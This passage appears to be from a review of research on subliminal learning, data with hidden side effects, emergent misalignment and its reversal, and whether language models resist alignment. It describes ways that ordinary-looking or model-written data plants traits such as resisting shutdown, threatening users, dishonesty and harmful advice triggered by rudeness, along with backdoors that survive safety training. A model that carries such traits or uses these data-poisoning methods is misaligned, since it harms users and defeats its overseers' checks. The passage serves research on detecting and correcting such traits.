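*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps keep strengthening the trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the network three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and trained a student to copy only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The weight changes from copying were nearly unrelated to those that would improve digit recognition, but the two had a slight positive overlap on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the overlapping part of each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

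Language models also pass on traits more strongly when they share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models, some of which had the same starting weights or had seen the pretraining text in the same order. They counted the students whose probability of naming the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

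| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A different starting model greatly weakens the effect but does not rule it out. Tang and colleagues also found that the effect does not require an elaborate code in the numbers. They replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws, matching only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family.

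Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to keep the student from inheriting the trait by adding a KL penalty towards the original model, which they applied at full strength for the first third of training and then faded to zero. The penalty cut the average rise in how often the student named the animal from 3.0 points to 0.2 with number sequences, and from 3.3 to 0.85 with reasoning traces, while preserving most of the gain in mathematics. It worked less well when they applied it late in training. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, however, the same method lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because learning sped up again as the penalty faded.

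Feng and colleagues found that penalising changes to the weights made subliminal learning stronger. A stronger KL penalty had the same effect in a related experiment with preference data. They suspect that these restrictions favour simple changes, and learning a preference for cats may be simpler than learning thousands of separate number patterns. So the best protection is still to know the teacher's traits before training on its output.

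### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Ordinary answers can also teach a behaviour that they don't display. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such data. One of its methods writes short descriptions of possible datasets, generates data from them, trains a small Qwen model on the results, and varies the best descriptions for the next round. A good dataset has to teach the target behaviour, look like normal training data, and give model judges no clue to its effect.

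The search produced 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, and talking as if living in the nineteenth century. One dataset contained answers to everyday questions that had nothing to do with distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

These effects depend less on the starting model than effects carried by numbers do. When the researchers trained five other models from the Qwen and Llama families, 72% of the datasets affected all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effects the model judges had predicted correctly, and 53% for those whose effects every judge had predicted wrongly.

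Twenty-one machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of training on 64 datasets. In 63% of trials, they named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours, and a leading language model scored 86%. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Careful reading by experts is therefore weak protection against unwanted traits, though models can help.

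Many of the effects are small, and some disappear when the researchers repeat the training. The researchers also looked for side effects on purpose, so their results don't show how often side effects arise by accident, though they sometimes do. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used that finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

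### Broad misalignment undone with few examples

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on bad advice has a similar effect. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

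Wang and colleagues then took a model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had misaligned and fine-tuned it on correct code. About 120 correct examples cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice cut the score to 0.5%. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the number of examples needed at 200 or "a few hundred", still a small fraction of the 6,000 that misaligned the model.

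The score came from GPT-4o's grading of responses to 44 prompts. On a wider set of prompts, every kind of bad behaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 training steps. Training on unrelated, good health advice suppressed the model's general bad behaviour, but it still wrote insecure code, the habit that had started the problem, more often than the model corrected with good code.

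The researchers think the insecure code strengthened a character GPT-4o had already learned in pretraining, rather than creating a new one. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that also appears when it reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If a few thousand examples only strengthen an existing character, it makes sense that a few hundred can weaken it.

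Askin and colleagues also found misalignment easy to reverse. Training on good answers to almost any kind of request, from summaries to medical advice, brought misalignment close to zero, whatever kind of request had introduced it. Training with a well-behaved teacher also worked, whereas a misaligned teacher only partly corrupted a student. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference.

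Other experiments give reasons for caution about how easily misalignment can be trained out. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to cure models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it. Easy reversal of such a fragile effect is weak evidence that habits a model has learned more thoroughly can also be reversed easily.

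### The argument that models resist correction

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want, is easily undone. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A computer can store text in fewer bits if a model predicts it well, because likely words get short codes. For example, a word with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so when it fits new data, it loses some precision on the old.

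The loss falls mainly on the smaller dataset. Suppose pretraining used 10,000 times as many examples as alignment training. Lengthening the code for every pretraining example by 0.001 bits adds as much to the total as lengthening every alignment example by 10 bits. The cheapest way to make room is therefore to let the alignment examples get much worse. Ji and colleagues prove that, after a small disturbance, the model's fit to each dataset changes in roughly inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

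size of D₁ × change in fit to D₁ ≈ size of D₂ × change in fit to D₂.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further, and call the effect elasticity.

The theorem treats the model as compressing all the data together, but developers train on one dataset after another, and even a small later dataset can change a model a great deal. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation.

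Their first experiment tested whether a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves on to a later one. They saved versions of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Going back gave a lower training loss than going forward in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. However, the loss does not measure how many examples a change in behaviour needs, and it may have been lower simply because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

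The second experiment is closer to a real loss of alignment. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models trained on more first-stage examples scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and finished lower. A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, but it does not explain the lower final score. Scores also fell faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the second stage taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the models may have been learning from the new examples as well as returning to earlier behaviour.

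Harmless data is a better test of that return. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 3,000 examples from a general instruction dataset. Attempts to get harmful answers from one Qwen model originally succeeded 2.1% of the time. The rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples that pushed hardest on its weights, compared with 5.8% after training on moderate ones. Training on the hardest-pushing examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version, with a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18. This fits the elasticity argument, but the difference is modest. Many of those examples also called for very short answers, so a mismatch in format may have contributed to the rise in harmful answers.

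Ordinary training does not always undo alignment either. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming and tracked measures such as truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, but 28 of 60 improved and 30 got worse. If it steadily returned models to unaligned behaviour, most scores should have got worse. Reinforcement learning changed the scores by only 1.5 points on average.

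### Values taught through synthetic documents

A developer can also teach a value by training a model on documents that present it as normal. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, did this with compassion for animals, which few developers train for, so other training was less likely to confuse the result. They gave one copy of Llama 3.1 8B about 2,500 model-written documents, such as institutional reports that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. Another copy learned from a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then trained on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals. Their scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare were:

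| Taught with | Before ordinary training | After 2,500 ordinary examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples. The paper also claims that the effect survives later fine-tuning, and another test gives this some support. After ordinary training, a model taught with the animal documents still showed more compassion towards people than one taught with documents about urban density.

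The table can't show how much of the taught value remained. Ordinary training raised the second model's score by 11 points, although none of the new data was about animals. Both final scores are therefore probably due in part to the models getting better at answering questions. The documents also contained 27 times as much text that counted towards training as the answers did, so their early lead may have come from the amount of text rather than its form.

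In a separate experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not. This agrees with Elcock and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning disturbs existing behaviour less. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also cite work by Tice and colleagues (2025), in which the effects of similar documents survived supervised fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the results differ because Tice and colleagues trained the model on the documents before it had learned to follow instructions. Testing this explanation would require varying the order while keeping the documents and later training the same.

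### What decides whether a correction works

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing habits that models learned at different times. GPT-4o had already learned to be a harmless assistant before it was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, so training on correct code only had to restore that earlier behaviour. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, the models had learned the good behaviour recently, and bad examples removed it. Both results suggest that a model easily loses a habit it learned late from little data, whether good or bad. The safe answers had also changed habits from pretraining, so a few thousand examples can change an old habit without changing it permanently.

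Correction data also has to cover the situations in which the habit appears. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 model-written stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. The other 5,900 stories, in which characters gave good advice to polite people, did not prevent the habit, because they never showed how to respond to an insult. Adding more polite examples would probably fail to correct it for the same reason. Similarly, teaching agents four human words left their other six invented words unchanged.

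Ordinary testing could easily miss such a trait. If one test conversation in 100 includes a rude user, about ten of 1,000 conversations will, and there is a 17% chance that none of those ten contains harmful advice. A hundred conversations with rude users would almost certainly reveal the problem, but the tester would have to think of trying them. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that some deliberately hidden behaviours can survive safety training.

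Smaller changes in a test can also hide an inherited trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that inherited traits can disappear when the model's background instructions differ between training and testing. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned their teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

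None of the corrections used human feedback. Models wrote the correct code and health advice for GPT-4o, and the good answers that Askin and colleagues used. People wrote the film reviews that Ji and colleagues used, but the negative ones were used to reverse the good behaviour. Human writing is not always safer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned within ten training steps on harmless human datasets. However, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), human-written web pages about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while model-written questions and answers based on the same pages did. No one has measured how many human judgements it would take to remove an inherited trait.

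A model's internal activity can reveal changes that don't show in its answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) changed teachers by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. Students trained on numbers the teachers generated always picked up the pattern, even when their answers showed no sign of the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows traits through successive generations of students, also measures how far a student's activity has moved in its teacher's direction. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, the internal changes kept growing even when some of the behaviour partly recovered.

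Wang and colleagues saw the same gap between internal activity and behaviour when they mixed good and bad training examples. The pattern associated with dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad, although the model's misalignment score on the 44 test prompts was still zero. The score rose only when at least 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.
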